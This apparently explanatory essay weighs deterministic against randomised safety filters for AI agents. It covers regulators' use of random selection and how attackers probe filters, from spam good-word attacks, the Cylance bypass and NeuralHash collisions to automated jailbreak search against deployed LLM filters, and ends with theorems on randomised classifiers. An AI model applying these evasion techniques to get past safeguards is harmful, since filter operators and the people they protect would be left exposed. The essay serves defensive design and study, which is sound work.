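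If an attacker can confuse the model, the worst outcome is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, so designers should limit those tools. One suggestion is to give the model no more privileges than the person whose text it is handling. An agent reading a supplier's email then couldn't make payments, because the supplier can't. David C also advises against using language models in systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

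This is an argument for safeguards that an attacker's text cannot influence, whether or not they are repeatable. If a random-number generator decides which emails are reviewed, the text of an email cannot affect whether it is selected. But an attacker's text can influence a language model used as a judge, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same message.

In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may act differently on prompts that appear identical, which complicates "reproducibility and assurance". They recommend constraints that agents cannot override and layers of safeguards that range from rule-based filters to machine-learning ones, but they do not require agents or filters to be deterministic. They also suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy.

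The agencies also warn that simple rules can fail when a system checks an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and reuses the answer. If the firm removes a fraudulent printing company from its approved list at noon, a gate that loaded the list at nine will keep approving payments to that company. Its results would be repeatable and correctly logged, but based on an outdated "allow" decision. The agencies recommend checking authorisation at every request.

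In Singapore, IMDA recommends limiting agents' access to tools and requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It says payments above a set amount, for example, might need approval. It also recommends auditing the human reviewers, because people tend to trust automated systems too readily. These controls can use fixed rules, whose guarantees depend on how completely they cover the agent's actions. In a later notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asks for explicit limits on autonomous planning and execution, and for people to be able to review and reverse what agents do.

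### Where regulators use chance

Regulators also require randomness in some settings. US transport rules, for instance, make employers test commercial truck and bus drivers at random for drugs and alcohol. Employers must select drivers by a scientifically valid method, such as a computer-based random-number generator, and every driver must have an equal chance of selection in each draw. The tests must be unannounced and spread through the year, so drivers know the rule and the consequences of breaking it but not when they will next be tested.

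German tax law regulates software that works much like a safety filter. Tax offices can process returns automatically, using risk-management software to decide which ones an official should examine. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code requires the system to select a sufficient number of cases at random for full examination. Officials must also examine the cases the software flags, be able to select others themselves, and review the system regularly. The random selection gives them a chance to find errors in returns the software did not flag.

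The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns through its National Research Program to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to improve how it selects other returns for audit. Random selections can arouse suspicion because they are hard to distinguish from deliberate ones when nobody can check the draw. In 2022, the Treasury's inspector general for tax had to look into the program's selections after *The New York Times* reported that they included two former FBI leaders whom President Trump had repeatedly attacked.

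Gambling regulators face that problem with every machine they approve. Nevada's rules require slot machines to select outcomes at random, to pass a statistical test of whether those outcomes occur as often as they should, and to have a theoretical payout of at least 75% of the money wagered. Regulators can examine the machine, the odds and the results, even though players cannot predict the next spin. This kind of certification requires trust in the testing laboratory and the machine's operator, whereas cryptographic methods can let outsiders check a particular draw.

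In each of these examples, the law controls the odds or the method of selection and leaves individual results to chance. Most also use randomness to decide whom to inspect, while the rules of conduct stay fixed. A randomised safety filter might go further and block one harmless message while passing another just like it. Random drug tests and audits are therefore better precedents for random review of payments than for random refusals.

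### The legal case for predictability

Lawyers value predictable decisions partly because similar cases should have similar results. If two suppliers send equivalent invoices and the filter blocks only one, the firm needs a reason for the difference. A deterministic filter guarantees equal treatment only when the inputs are identical and the filter is in the same state. It may still treat two invoices differently because of an irrelevant change in wording, or block one group's honest invoices more often than another's.

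People also need notice of a rule to follow it. Among the ways a ruler can fail to make law, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) lists keeping rules from the people they bind and changing them so often that nobody can plan around them. People can learn a rule from a published payment limit but not from a neural network's weights, even if the network is deterministic.

Finally, people need to be able to contest a decision. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or rights. The postponement does not name this article but covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the right may have little practical effect before December 2027. The European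 consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge unfair or wrong decisions without explanations.

Financial rules make similar demands. Under Regulation B, a US credit rule, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Stating that the applicant's credit score was too low is not enough. In Canada, the federal supervisor's guideline on managing models, E-23, takes effect in May 2027. Friesen (2026) reported in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers there had under a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions.

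Replaying a decision can support an explanation by confirming what the system did, but not why. A deterministic network could refuse the same loan 1,000 times without anyone at the bank understanding the reason. By contrast, a school that allocates its last places by lottery can fully explain each decision, even though nobody could have predicted the outcome.

In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that police could not stop drivers at will, without any grounds for suspicion, to check their papers. The Court objected to the officers' unrestrained discretion, and it left open the possibility of checkpoints where officers question all oncoming drivers. Two justices added that stopping every tenth car might also be acceptable. A fixed procedure protects drivers by preventing officers from choosing whom to stop, and a properly controlled random draw can do the same.

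### What if people game the rule?

The main objection to publishing rules is that people adjust their behaviour to stay just inside them. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so people with something to hide may split their money into smaller deposits. Congress kept the threshold public and in 1986 made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report. The payment gate has the same weakness. A fraudster who cannot get $900 past it might send two invoices for $450. To stop this, the firm would need a cap on total payments or some other rule.

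Another reply is to publish the rule but keep the checking method secret. US tax rules are public, but the law lets the IRS withhold the standards it uses to select returns for audit if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. Section 88(5) of the German code forbids publishing details of the risk-management system where this could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. Equal treatment is usually an argument for openness, but here it also supports secrecy, because taxpayers who learned what the software ignores could pay less than others who owed the same.

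Secrecy works best when people can comply without knowing the secret. A supplier can send an honest invoice without knowing that the learned filter blocks scores above 0.80, or which payments a human will review that week. A secret limit on what the supplier may charge is much harder to defend, because the supplier has to follow that limit.

Keeping the threshold secret also means that honest people must rely on someone else to audit the filter. If the filter wrongly blocks an invoice, the supplier still needs an explanation and a way to appeal, and someone independent needs access to the threshold to check that the firm applied it evenly. An attacker can still learn about a secret threshold by probing the filter online. A secret inspection schedule is harder to learn this way, as long as past inspections do not reveal the next one. How much this uncertainty deters people depends on what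 they would lose if they were caught in an inspection.

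## How does an attacker search for inputs that a fixed filter lets through?

Attackers can start with a harmful message that the filter blocks, make small changes to it, and keep the changes that bring it closer to passing, rather than trying messages at random. The message must also stay harmful, since a fraudster gains nothing by getting a fake invoice through without its request for money. The speed of the search depends mostly on what the attacker can see.

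An attacker who has the filter's weights has the most information. A learned filter computes its score arithmetically, so the attacker can use calculus to find the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The attacker then changes the input in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and repeats. This works especially well on images because a program can change every pixel by an amount too small to notice, but can't make such small changes to a word.

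An attacker who sees only verdicts learns less from each query, because a block doesn't reveal whether the message nearly passed. Verdicts are more informative near the boundary between passing and blocked messages, where a small change can flip the result. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the original method for searching near this boundary needed more than 100,000 queries to work reliably on an image classifier, and that later versions cut that by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

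An attacker can also search on an imitation, such as a public model trained for the same task, and send only the finished message to the real filter. The message often gets past the real filter too, an effect researchers call transfer, because models that learned from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the search itself causes no blocked attempts on the real filter, but that the result succeeds less often than one tailored to that filter. The attacker could improve the imitation by training it on the real filter's verdicts, but collecting those verdicts would mean having some messages blocked.

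### What determinism adds

All these searches are easier when the filter is deterministic, because the attacker can tell which change to an input altered the verdict. An auditor can use the same property to trace why the filter wrongly blocked an invoice.

Random errors in the verdicts would slow the attacker down, though perhaps not by much. If a filter were wrong 10% of the time, independently on each try, submitting the same input five times and taking the majority verdict would reduce the error rate to under 1%. This takes five times as many queries, which is easy on a private copy but could be difficult on a live system that punishes blocked attempts.

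Determinism matters more after the search than during it, because a message that passes an exact copy of the filter will also pass the live one. This holds as long as both are in the same state and the score isn't so close to the threshold that rounding decides the verdict.

An attacker who finds a message that gets past the filter can reuse it or sell it. If a hundred firms rent the same filter from one vendor and run the same version with the same settings, a message that gets past it at one firm will get past it at all of them. The work of the search is then spread over every use. The message keeps working until somebody notices the fraud and the vendor changes the filter.

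### The payment example, with and without a copy

If the learned filter misses 1 in 1,000 harmful messages and those misses are scattered at random, the attacker has no better method than trying one variant after another. An attacker with a copy of the filter, testing one variant every tenth of a second, would find a miss in under two minutes on average.

Now suppose that the attacker has no copy and that the firm suspends any sender after five blocked messages. The chance that at least one of five different messages passes is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The attacker would need about 200 accounts on average to get one message through.

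Determinism has no effect on that 0.5%. A randomised filter that gave every harmful message a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing would yield the same figure. The two filters differ in how much a copy helps and in what a success is worth:

| | Attacker has a copy | Attacker has no copy |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic filter | About 1,000 private tries to find a miss, which then passes live every time | 0.5% chance per account, after which the same message passes every time |
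| Randomised filter | Private tries don't show what will pass live, so still 0.5% per account | 0.5% chance per account, after which the same message has a 0.1% chance on its next use |

The attacker therefore gains most from having a copy of a deterministic filter. Without a copy, the attacker has to search where the firm can see the attempts. If the filter is randomised, a message that passes in a private search may still be blocked when the attacker sends it. The table makes the randomised filter look stronger than it is, since real ones let some messages through more often than others, and a copy would help the attacker find those messages.

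Assuming that attackers guess at random makes a filter look safer than it is, because attackers who learn from each verdict do far better. Debenedetti and colleagues tested such attacks on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. An existing attack needed 225 queries to reach a chosen level of distortion, and the detector flagged 172 of them. Their own version of the attack needed 311 queries, but the detector flagged only 79.

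They argue that attackers should count flagged queries. If each query costs c₀ and each flagged one costs a further c_flagged, the total cost is Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimated that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Meta, for example, blocked users from posting for a day after seven violations but allowed up to 1,000 photos in an album. At seven flags per account, the existing attack would use up 25 accounts and the stealthier one 12. These account numbers are estimates because the detector was a paid service designed to receive such images, and it suspended nobody.

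So suspending accounts makes online probing harder, and how much harder depends on how difficult it is to get a new account. Getting twelve suppliers approved, each with a bank account and a trading history, is much harder than creating twelve throwaway email addresses. In the same study, at least half of the queries made by every existing attack were flagged, which gives a defender plenty of data for finding patterns across accounts.

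The same trade-off appears with language models. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that automated search could get past filters that leading companies had deployed, but triggered many flags in the process. But in July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, reported that two of four leading models had withstood every attack the group's testers ran.

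### Spam filters in 2005

Much of the clearest evidence comes from older and simpler filters. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied two types of spam filter then in common use. Both gave each word a weight, positive if it was typical of spam and negative if it was typical of legitimate mail, and blocked a message when the total exceeded a threshold. A spammer could therefore leave the advertisement unchanged and add words with negative weights until the total fell below the threshold.

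Lowd and Meek trained the filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and set each to block 10% of honest mail. They then measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Random words from a dictionary made things worse for the spammer, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked well, even though choosing them required no contact with the filter. Sending test messages to the filter produced much shorter lists:

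| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| From public text, with no tests | 112 words | 149 words |
| By testing until enough words helped | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| By testing to find the strongest words | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

The maximum entropy filter did better on ordinary mail, with 31% fewer misses at the same false-alarm rate. But a spammer who could test the filters could beat this one much more easily, because it put very large weights on a few words. An auditor who compared the filters only on past mail would have recommended the one that was easier to beat.

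Lowd and Meek argue that whether nine words are worth tens of thousands of test messages depends on how often the spammer can use the words. For a spammer who wants to reach 10 million inboxes behind the same filter, 100,000 tests are reasonable, but for 1,000 inboxes even 10,000 might be too many. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek treated the search as a mathematical problem and gave efficient methods for learning enough about this kind of filter to evade it, using only the filter's answers.

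They doubted that noisy answers would protect a filter, because a spammer could average out the errors by sending more tests. The noise would also make the filter misclassify honest mail. Retraining was the only defence they found effective. In a preliminary experiment, word lists found by testing made the naive Bayes filter block 63% to 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter more than 99% less. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. A spammer could then start again, so the outcome depends on whether the firm can retrain faster than spammers can search.

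These filters are outdated. Large email providers now also weigh evidence that a spammer can't change by editing the text, such as the past behaviour of the server that sent the message.

### An antivirus product in 2019

Cylance sold antivirus software that used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. Because the software ran on customers' computers, anyone who obtained it could study it in private. In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it had done so and found a set of text strings that made the network treat malicious files as harmless. SecurityWeek reported that the strings came from a video game and that the product seemed to give special treatment to files associated with that game.

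The flaw in Cylance's antivirus filter was unusually easy to reuse. Adding the same strings to the end of a malicious file was often enough to get it through, so the attacker didn't need a new search for each program or the skill to rewrite one. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), published by the CERT Coordination Center, says that Skylight reported success with about 85% of the malicious files it tested, while Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. The center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, thought the attack would take little effort at either rate.

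Cylance patched its product three days after the announcement. It added checks for tampering, made the model less dependent on any one group of features, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought attackers could "almost certainly" still manipulate the remaining features to evade the model, judging by how often researchers had fooled other neural networks. It advised firms to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

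### Image filters on people's own devices

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image that is meant to stay the same, or nearly so, when someone resizes or compresses the image. An ordinary cryptographic hash would change completely if a single pixel changed. With perceptual hashes, a company can compare users' images with known illegal ones without storing the originals. The calculation is deterministic because the comparison would be useless if the same image could produce two different fingerprints.

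In August 2021, Apple announced that it would check photos for known child sexual abuse images before they left a user's device for iCloud storage. A neural network called NeuralHash would compute each photo's fingerprint, so it had to be on the device. Schneier on Security's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) noted on 18 August that somebody had found an early version in iOS 14.3, iPhone software released the previous December. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), on Michael Tsai's blog, records that within hours of the code's publication somebody else claimed to have produced two different images with the same fingerprint. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* reported Apple's reply that the extracted version was out of date and that the company would not use it.

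In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) took the network from a Mac and tested it on 10,000 ordinary photographs. They used gradients to change the fingerprint of every photograph, in about five steps on average and with alterations that were hard to see. They stopped as soon as any of the fingerprint's 96 bits changed, so a system that accepted near matches would still have caught many of those images. But when they required up to half the bits to change, they again succeeded every time, with somewhat larger alterations.

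The copy also helped in causing false alarms. Struppek and colleagues used dog photographs in place of the banned images, then altered unrelated pictures until each one's fingerprint matched that of a dog photograph. They succeeded with about 90% of the pictures. This was harder, taking about 1,190 steps on average, but it means that someone could send an innocent person pictures that would set off the filter. Apple had planned a second, unpublished fingerprint check on its servers to catch such doctored pictures. That check would not have caught banned images that the filter missed, because it applied only to images that had already matched.

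Some of NeuralHash's weaknesses could be exploited without gradients. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) found that NeuralHash's output changed almost linearly with its input, which made it predictable to an attacker who could see only fingerprints. A simple modification removed this property and blocked some, but not all, of the attacks.

Older fingerprinting methods that don't use neural networks fared no better. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested five, including one from Facebook, against an attacker who could obtain the fingerprint of any image but didn't know how the software calculated it. Of 10,000 attempts against each method, all succeeded against four methods and all but one succeeded against the fifth. Seeing fingerprints is a big advantage over seeing only "match" or "no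 match", but attackers can realistically have that access when their own phones calculate the fingerprints.

Jain and colleagues also considered two fixes. A company could add altered images to its list as it found them, but the attack could produce many different alterations of the same picture, so the list would never be complete. The company could also accept looser matches, but the researchers estimated that a threshold loose enough to make the attack hard would probably flag more than a billion images a day across a large messaging service, nearly all of them innocent.

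Apple postponed its system in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, after a public dispute that was mostly about privacy. Nobody tested the finished system under attack, so the experiments apply only to its central component, but that is the part that matters for offline search. Struppek and colleagues think such attacks will probably always be possible when the filter runs on the user's device, because the attacker then has the model.

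### Can the firm keep its filter secret?

A firm could try to protect its filter by refusing to give anyone a copy, but cryptographers have distrusted that kind of defence since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, published his principles for military codes. One principle was that an enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble, which the mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened to "the enemy knows the system". Another was that the key should be easy to change. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) draws the general lesson that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily.

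A learned filter is hard to keep secret and hard to replace if it leaks. Its weights may fill gigabytes, every machine that runs it needs a copy, and replacing them means training and testing a new model. The new model may still share many of the old one's misses, because inputs that fool one model often fool another. By contrast, if an encryption key is stolen, messages encrypted with a new key are as safe as messages were before the theft. The filter's threshold is easier to change than its weights, but changing it also alters how many honest messages the filter blocks.

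How long the details stay secret depends mainly on where the filter runs. NeuralHash was on iPhones, unnoticed, for about eight months, then became public within weeks of Apple's announcement, once people had a reason to look. Cylance had to put its model on every customer's computers. A filter that runs only on the firm's servers can stay secret far longer, because an attacker would have to break in, bribe an employee or wait for a leak.

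An attacker can still search for such inputs when the filter is secret. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* that attackers can probe a live classifier with the same access as any honest user, then base new attacks on whatever passed. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on users' devices, cites successful attacks on perceptual hashes that ran on a server, where the attacker could make only a limited number of queries. It adds that a change to an image that works against one such hash is likely to work against many others. In Lowd and Meek's experiment, spammers could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer, without testing the filter.

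Secrecy can stop an attacker from searching freely and unseen. In the payment example, an attacker with a copy of the filter is almost certain to find a miss within an hour, while one without a copy has a 0.5% chance per account if guessing at random. That is a large benefit, and under Kerckhoffs's principle a firm may take advantage of it but should not rely on it. If the filter is the firm's only defense against forged invoices, that protection ends when the weights leak, and the firm may not find out for months.

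Sethi and colleagues also warn against a filter that is strict about everything it can measure. Such a filter is harder to evade, but an attacker who evades it has learned to look just like an honest user, so the firm has nothing left to detect the attack with. They suggest hiding the importance of some informative features from anyone who probes the filter, so that attackers don't learn to imitate them. For instance, the payment filter might judge invoices by their wording alone, while the firm separately watches for odd sending times. The firm could then still notice a message that got past the filter, perhaps too late to stop the first payment but in time to stop a second.

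An auditor who wants to replay decisions independently needs a full copy of the filter, which is also what the attacker wants, and every extra copy could leak. The firm can instead let the auditor run tests on its premises, but then the auditor has to trust the firm's machines. With a keyed filter, the firm and the auditor would only have to keep a short key secret.

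## Can a random choice between filters beat every fixed filter?

An attacker who has a copy of a fixed filter can use it to search for messages that get through. One defense is to keep several filters and pick one at random for each message, so that even an attacker with copies of all of them doesn't know which one the next message will face. Theorists' answers about whether this reduces errors seem to contradict each other because they count different things as errors.

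Their usual measure is adversarial risk, the expected error when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input:

R(h) = E[ max P(h(x′) ≠ y) ]

Here h is the filter, x is an input and y is its correct label. The maximum is over the changed versions x′ that the attacker may choose, P is the probability of a wrong verdict over the filter's random draw, and E averages over inputs. The permitted changes might be those too small to see in an image, or any rewording of a forged invoice that keeps the request for payment. A fixed filter makes no random draw, so its risk is the share of inputs for which some permitted change produces a wrong verdict.

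The attacker knows the filters and the odds but has to choose x′ before the draw. The measure allows one attempt per input, so it leaves out attackers who resend a message until it passes.

### The game-theoretic case for mixing

Pinot and colleagues treat classification under attack as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on by changing only its own. If the attacker isn't penalised for altering inputs, there can be a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every input as far as possible towards the line between the two classes, whether or not this helps, and the defender has no useful reply. Against a self-driving car, this would mean altering every image the camera might record. Pinot and colleagues think that is unrealistic, so they penalise the attacker either for each altered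 input or for the size of the alterations. The attacker then maximises the error rate minus λ times the penalty, where λ is between 0 and 1.

With this penalty, no pair of fixed strategies is stable. The attacker moves every input that can reach the other side of the line across it and leaves the rest unchanged. The defender can then do better by reversing the labels close to the line, where the altered inputs now are. But that creates new weak points, so the attacker should switch to a different attack.

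The same reasoning shows how to build a mixture. Starting from any fixed classifier, the defender finds the best attack on it, then finds the classifier that does best against that attack. The defender uses the original classifier most of the time and the second one the rest of the time. An attack that works well on one tends to fail on the other, and for suitable odds the mixture has a strictly lower penalised risk than the original.

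Pinot and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing in which eight attacks succeed against the best ordinary classifier. Adversarial training, a standard defence that retrains a classifier on altered inputs, stops five of them but lets four new ones succeed, leaving seven. With a 50:50 mixture, two of the original attacks always work, while the other six and three new ones each work half the time, for an average of 6.5. Their theorem guarantees some improvement on any fixed classifier but doesn't quantify it.

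### What the attacker loses by not seeing the draw

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues worked out exactly how a mixture's risk relates to its members' risks. If attackers could see the draw first, they would tailor each disguise to the filter in use, and the mixture's risk would be the average of its members' risks. Attackers who can't see the draw must choose one disguise for the whole mixture.

For a given input, add up the probabilities of all the filters that the attacker could fool with a tailored disguise. Then subtract the largest total probability that any single disguise can fool. The difference is the matching penny gap. It takes its name from a game in which two players each hide a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If an attacker can fool either of two equally likely filters, but never both with the same disguise, the gap is 1 − ½ = ½. The general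 formula is

R(mixture) = average R(members) − expected gap.

The gap can be very large. In one of their examples, an attacker can always fool any of infinitely many classifiers, but only by changing the input in a direction specific to that classifier. Each classifier alone has a risk of 1, but a random choice among them has a risk of 0 because the attacker has no real chance of guessing the right direction.

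The gap can also be zero, as it is for classifiers with parallel boundaries. This applies to a firm that randomises only its filter's threshold. If the threshold is sometimes 0.70 and sometimes 0.90, a disguised message that scores below 0.70 always passes, so the attacker can aim for a score below 0.70 without knowing which threshold is in use.

A mixture is worth using only if it beats its best member, so the expected gap has to exceed the difference between the members' average risk and the lowest risk among them. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives a test for two classifiers with risks R₁ and R₂. Let q be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once. Mixing beats the better classifier exactly when q is greater than the difference between R₁ and R₂. The best odds are then 50:50,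 and the mixture's risk is ½(R₁ + R₂ − q). If the risks are 30% and 40% and q is 20%, the mixture's risk is 25%. If q is only 5%, the firm would do better to use the 30% classifier alone.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also found that mixing two classifiers cannot help if one's risk is more than double the other's, and that mixing M equally good classifiers can at best divide the risk by M. They think making q large is very hard in practice because attacks transfer between filters.

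Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a small example in which mixing does help. Half of the inputs belong to class 1 and sit at a single point. The other half belong to class 0 and are split equally among three points, to the left of the class 1 point, to its right and below it. The attacker can move any input by up to one unit, and the classifiers must be straight lines. The best straight line protects the class 1 point and one of the class 0 points, for a risk of 1/3.

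One such line protects the left point and another protects the right. An attacker can beat either line at the bottom point, but no single move there beats both. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker succeeds half the time at each of the three class 0 points, and the risk falls to 1/4. The formula gives the same answer, since the average risk of 1/3 minus the expected gap of 1/12 is 1/4.

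### For two classes, some fixed rule does at least as well

The coin in that example beats every straight line, but a fixed rule does not have to be a straight line. Suppose the defender assigns an input to class 1 only if both lines do. This rule classifies the class 1 point correctly because neither line errs there. At each of the other points, at least one line gives the right answer whatever the attacker does, so the rule does too. The rule therefore has zero risk, and the defender no longer needs the coin.

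Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any randomised classifier with two classes, some fixed classifier has an equal or lower adversarial risk. The theorem applies to a safety filter with two classes, allow and block.

The proof shows that the fixed classifier can be found among threshold rules built from the randomised filter. Suppose the randomised filter blocks input x with probability h(x). For each number α between 0 and 1, define a fixed rule that blocks x whenever h(x) is greater than α. If the randomised filter picks one of ten member filters with equal probability, this gives ten voting rules, ranging from "block if at least one of the ten flags it" to "block only if all ten do".

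Choosing α at random and then applying its rule blocks x with probability h(x), as the original filter did. The original is therefore equivalent to a mixture of fixed rules that differ only in their threshold, and such a mixture has no matching penny gap. If the filter has finitely many members, its risk is the average of the fixed rules' risks, so at least one fixed rule has a risk no higher than the filter's.

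The theorem also covers filters that add random noise to the input before judging it. For these filters, the fixed rule blocks an input if more than a set share of its noisy versions look harmful. This rule resembles randomised smoothing, an established way to prove that small changes to an input can't alter the verdict. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses a threshold of this kind for a classifier that flags inputs as unsafe. In practice, the software has to estimate the share from a sample of noisy versions, so verdicts on inputs near the threshold can still vary between runs unless the operator fixes the noise in advance.

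The fixed rule may be more complicated than any of the filters it replaces, just as a wedge formed by two lines is more complicated than one line. A firm that uses only simple filters of one kind might therefore still gain from choosing between them at random, but a firm that can freely combine its filters with "and" and "or" gains nothing, by this measure, from a random choice.

### Two checkers and a coin

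In an invented example that shows the theorem's scope, the payment firm has two checkers, A and B. An attacker can always disguise a forged invoice to get past either one, but no disguise works on both. Honest suppliers don't disguise their invoices. Each checker wrongly blocks 2% of honest invoices, and the two never wrongly block the same one.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Honest invoices blocked |
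|---|---|---|
| Use A alone, or B alone | 100% | 2% |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 50% | 2% |
| Block if either flags it | 0% | 4% |
| Block only if both flag it | 100% | 0% |

On both kinds of error, the coin is exactly halfway between the last two rules, so its total error is the average of theirs. Whatever share of messages comes from attackers, at least one of those two rules therefore does at least as well as the coin, even though the coin looks much better than either checker alone.

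This may not help the firm much. If 1 message in 200 is an attack, the total error is 3.98% for "either", 2.24% for the coin and 0.5% for "both". The fixed rule "both" beats the coin even though it lets every attack through, because attacks are rare and total error counts a stolen payment and a delayed invoice as equally bad.

The theorem still holds if the firm puts a price on each error. Suppose a successful attack costs $400 and wrongly blocking an invoice costs $5. The expected cost per message is then about $0.20 for "either", $1.10 for the coin and $2.00 for "both", so the firm should block an invoice if either checker flags it. "Either" remains the cheapest rule until a false alarm costs about $50, when all three rules cost the same.

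The coin can beat every fixed rule when there is a hard limit on false alarms. Suppose the firm has only enough staff to sort out 2% of honest invoices. "Either" now breaks the limit. A fixed rule based only on the two verdicts can block what A alone flags or what B alone flags, but blocking both kinds would bring the false alarms to 4%. The attacker uses the disguise that the rule ignores, so every fixed rule within the limit misses all the attacks. The coin also stays within the limit, and it stops half of them.

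The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the sum of the errors, not a limit on one of them. Statisticians have long known that a test may need randomness to reach an exact false-alarm rate. The firm can use the coin to compromise between two fixed rules when no fixed rule falls between them.

Real learned filters usually produce scores, so a firm can adjust how strict they are. The firm could raise both checkers' thresholds until together they wrongly blocked 2% of honest invoices, then block whatever either one flagged. This might stop more or fewer than half the attacks, depending on how the disguises scored. The case for a coin flip is therefore strongest when a firm has a strict limit on wrongly blocked invoices and a few checkers that give only yes-or-no answers.

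### Why the two theorems don't contradict each other

Pinot and colleagues show that some mixture of classifiers beats any fixed classifier, while Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that some fixed classifier matches any mixture. Both are right because only Pinot and colleagues impose a penalty on the attacker.

In the two-checker example, suppose 5% of messages come from attackers. Without a penalty, the total error is 4.4% for the coin, 3.8% for "either" and 5% for "both". Now suppose that disguising an invoice carries a penalty of a fifth of the value of a successful attack, and subtract it from the attacker's score, as Pinot and colleagues do. Against "either", no disguise works, so attackers don't use one and the score stays at 3.8%. Against "both", every disguise works, and the penalty lowers the score from 5% to 4%. Against the coin, every attacker uses a disguise but only half succeed,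 and the penalty lowers the score from 4.4% to 3.4%, so the coin now beats the two fixed rules.

Choosing between the checkers by coin toss beats every fixed filter on the penalised score only because that score counts the attacker's wasted effort as the defender's gain. The coin toss doesn't prevent any additional errors. The firm makes mistakes on 4.4% of messages with it, compared with 3.8% if it blocks whatever either checker flags. Counting the attacker's wasted effort makes sense if it persuades attackers to give up. If they carry on regardless, the firm should judge the filters by its own losses.

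### Filters with more than two verdicts

When a filter sorts messages into several categories, such as fraud, spam and honest mail, randomness can help even if the defender is free to choose any fixed rule.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe a case with three equally common inputs, each from a different class. The attacker can make any two of them look identical, but not all three. When two inputs look identical, a fixed rule must always pick the same one. An input is fully protected only if the rule picks it in both of its pairs, which is possible for only one of the three inputs. The best fixed risk is therefore 2/3. A classifier that picks between the two possible answers at random, with equal probability, is wrong half the time on each input, so its risk is 1/2.

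*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, explores when this happens. It represents each input as a dot and joins two dots if they belong to different classes and the attacker can make them look the same. In a ring of five dots, each joined to its two neighbours, a fixed classifier can protect at most two inputs, which can't be neighbours. Its risk is 3/5, compared with 1/2 for a randomised classifier. If the attacker can make any two inputs look the same but never three at once, a fixed classifier can protect only one input. As the number of classes grows, its risk approaches 1, while the randomised classifier's risk stays at 1/2.

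With only two classes, every line in the drawing joins a harmful input to a harmless one. Going around a ring therefore means alternating between the two, so no ring can have an odd number of dots. Randomness has no advantage without odd rings or groups of three or more inputs in which the attacker can confuse any pair.

These results cover finite sets of inputs, and even then, deciding whether the advantage exceeds a given size is computationally hard. They also matter less for safety than the number of categories might suggest. If the firm blocks both fraud and spam, confusing the two does no harm, and the only errors that matter are again those between "allow" and "block".

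### What running one checker saves

The fixed rule that matches a mixture can take more computation than the mixture, because it may have to run every checker. Under "block if either flags it", the firm can stop as soon as one checker flags an invoice, but most invoices are honest and have to pass both. Flipping a coin to choose one checker halves the computation for those invoices. With M checkers of equal size, drawing one at random takes 1/M of the computation of running them all, though the firm still has to store every checker.

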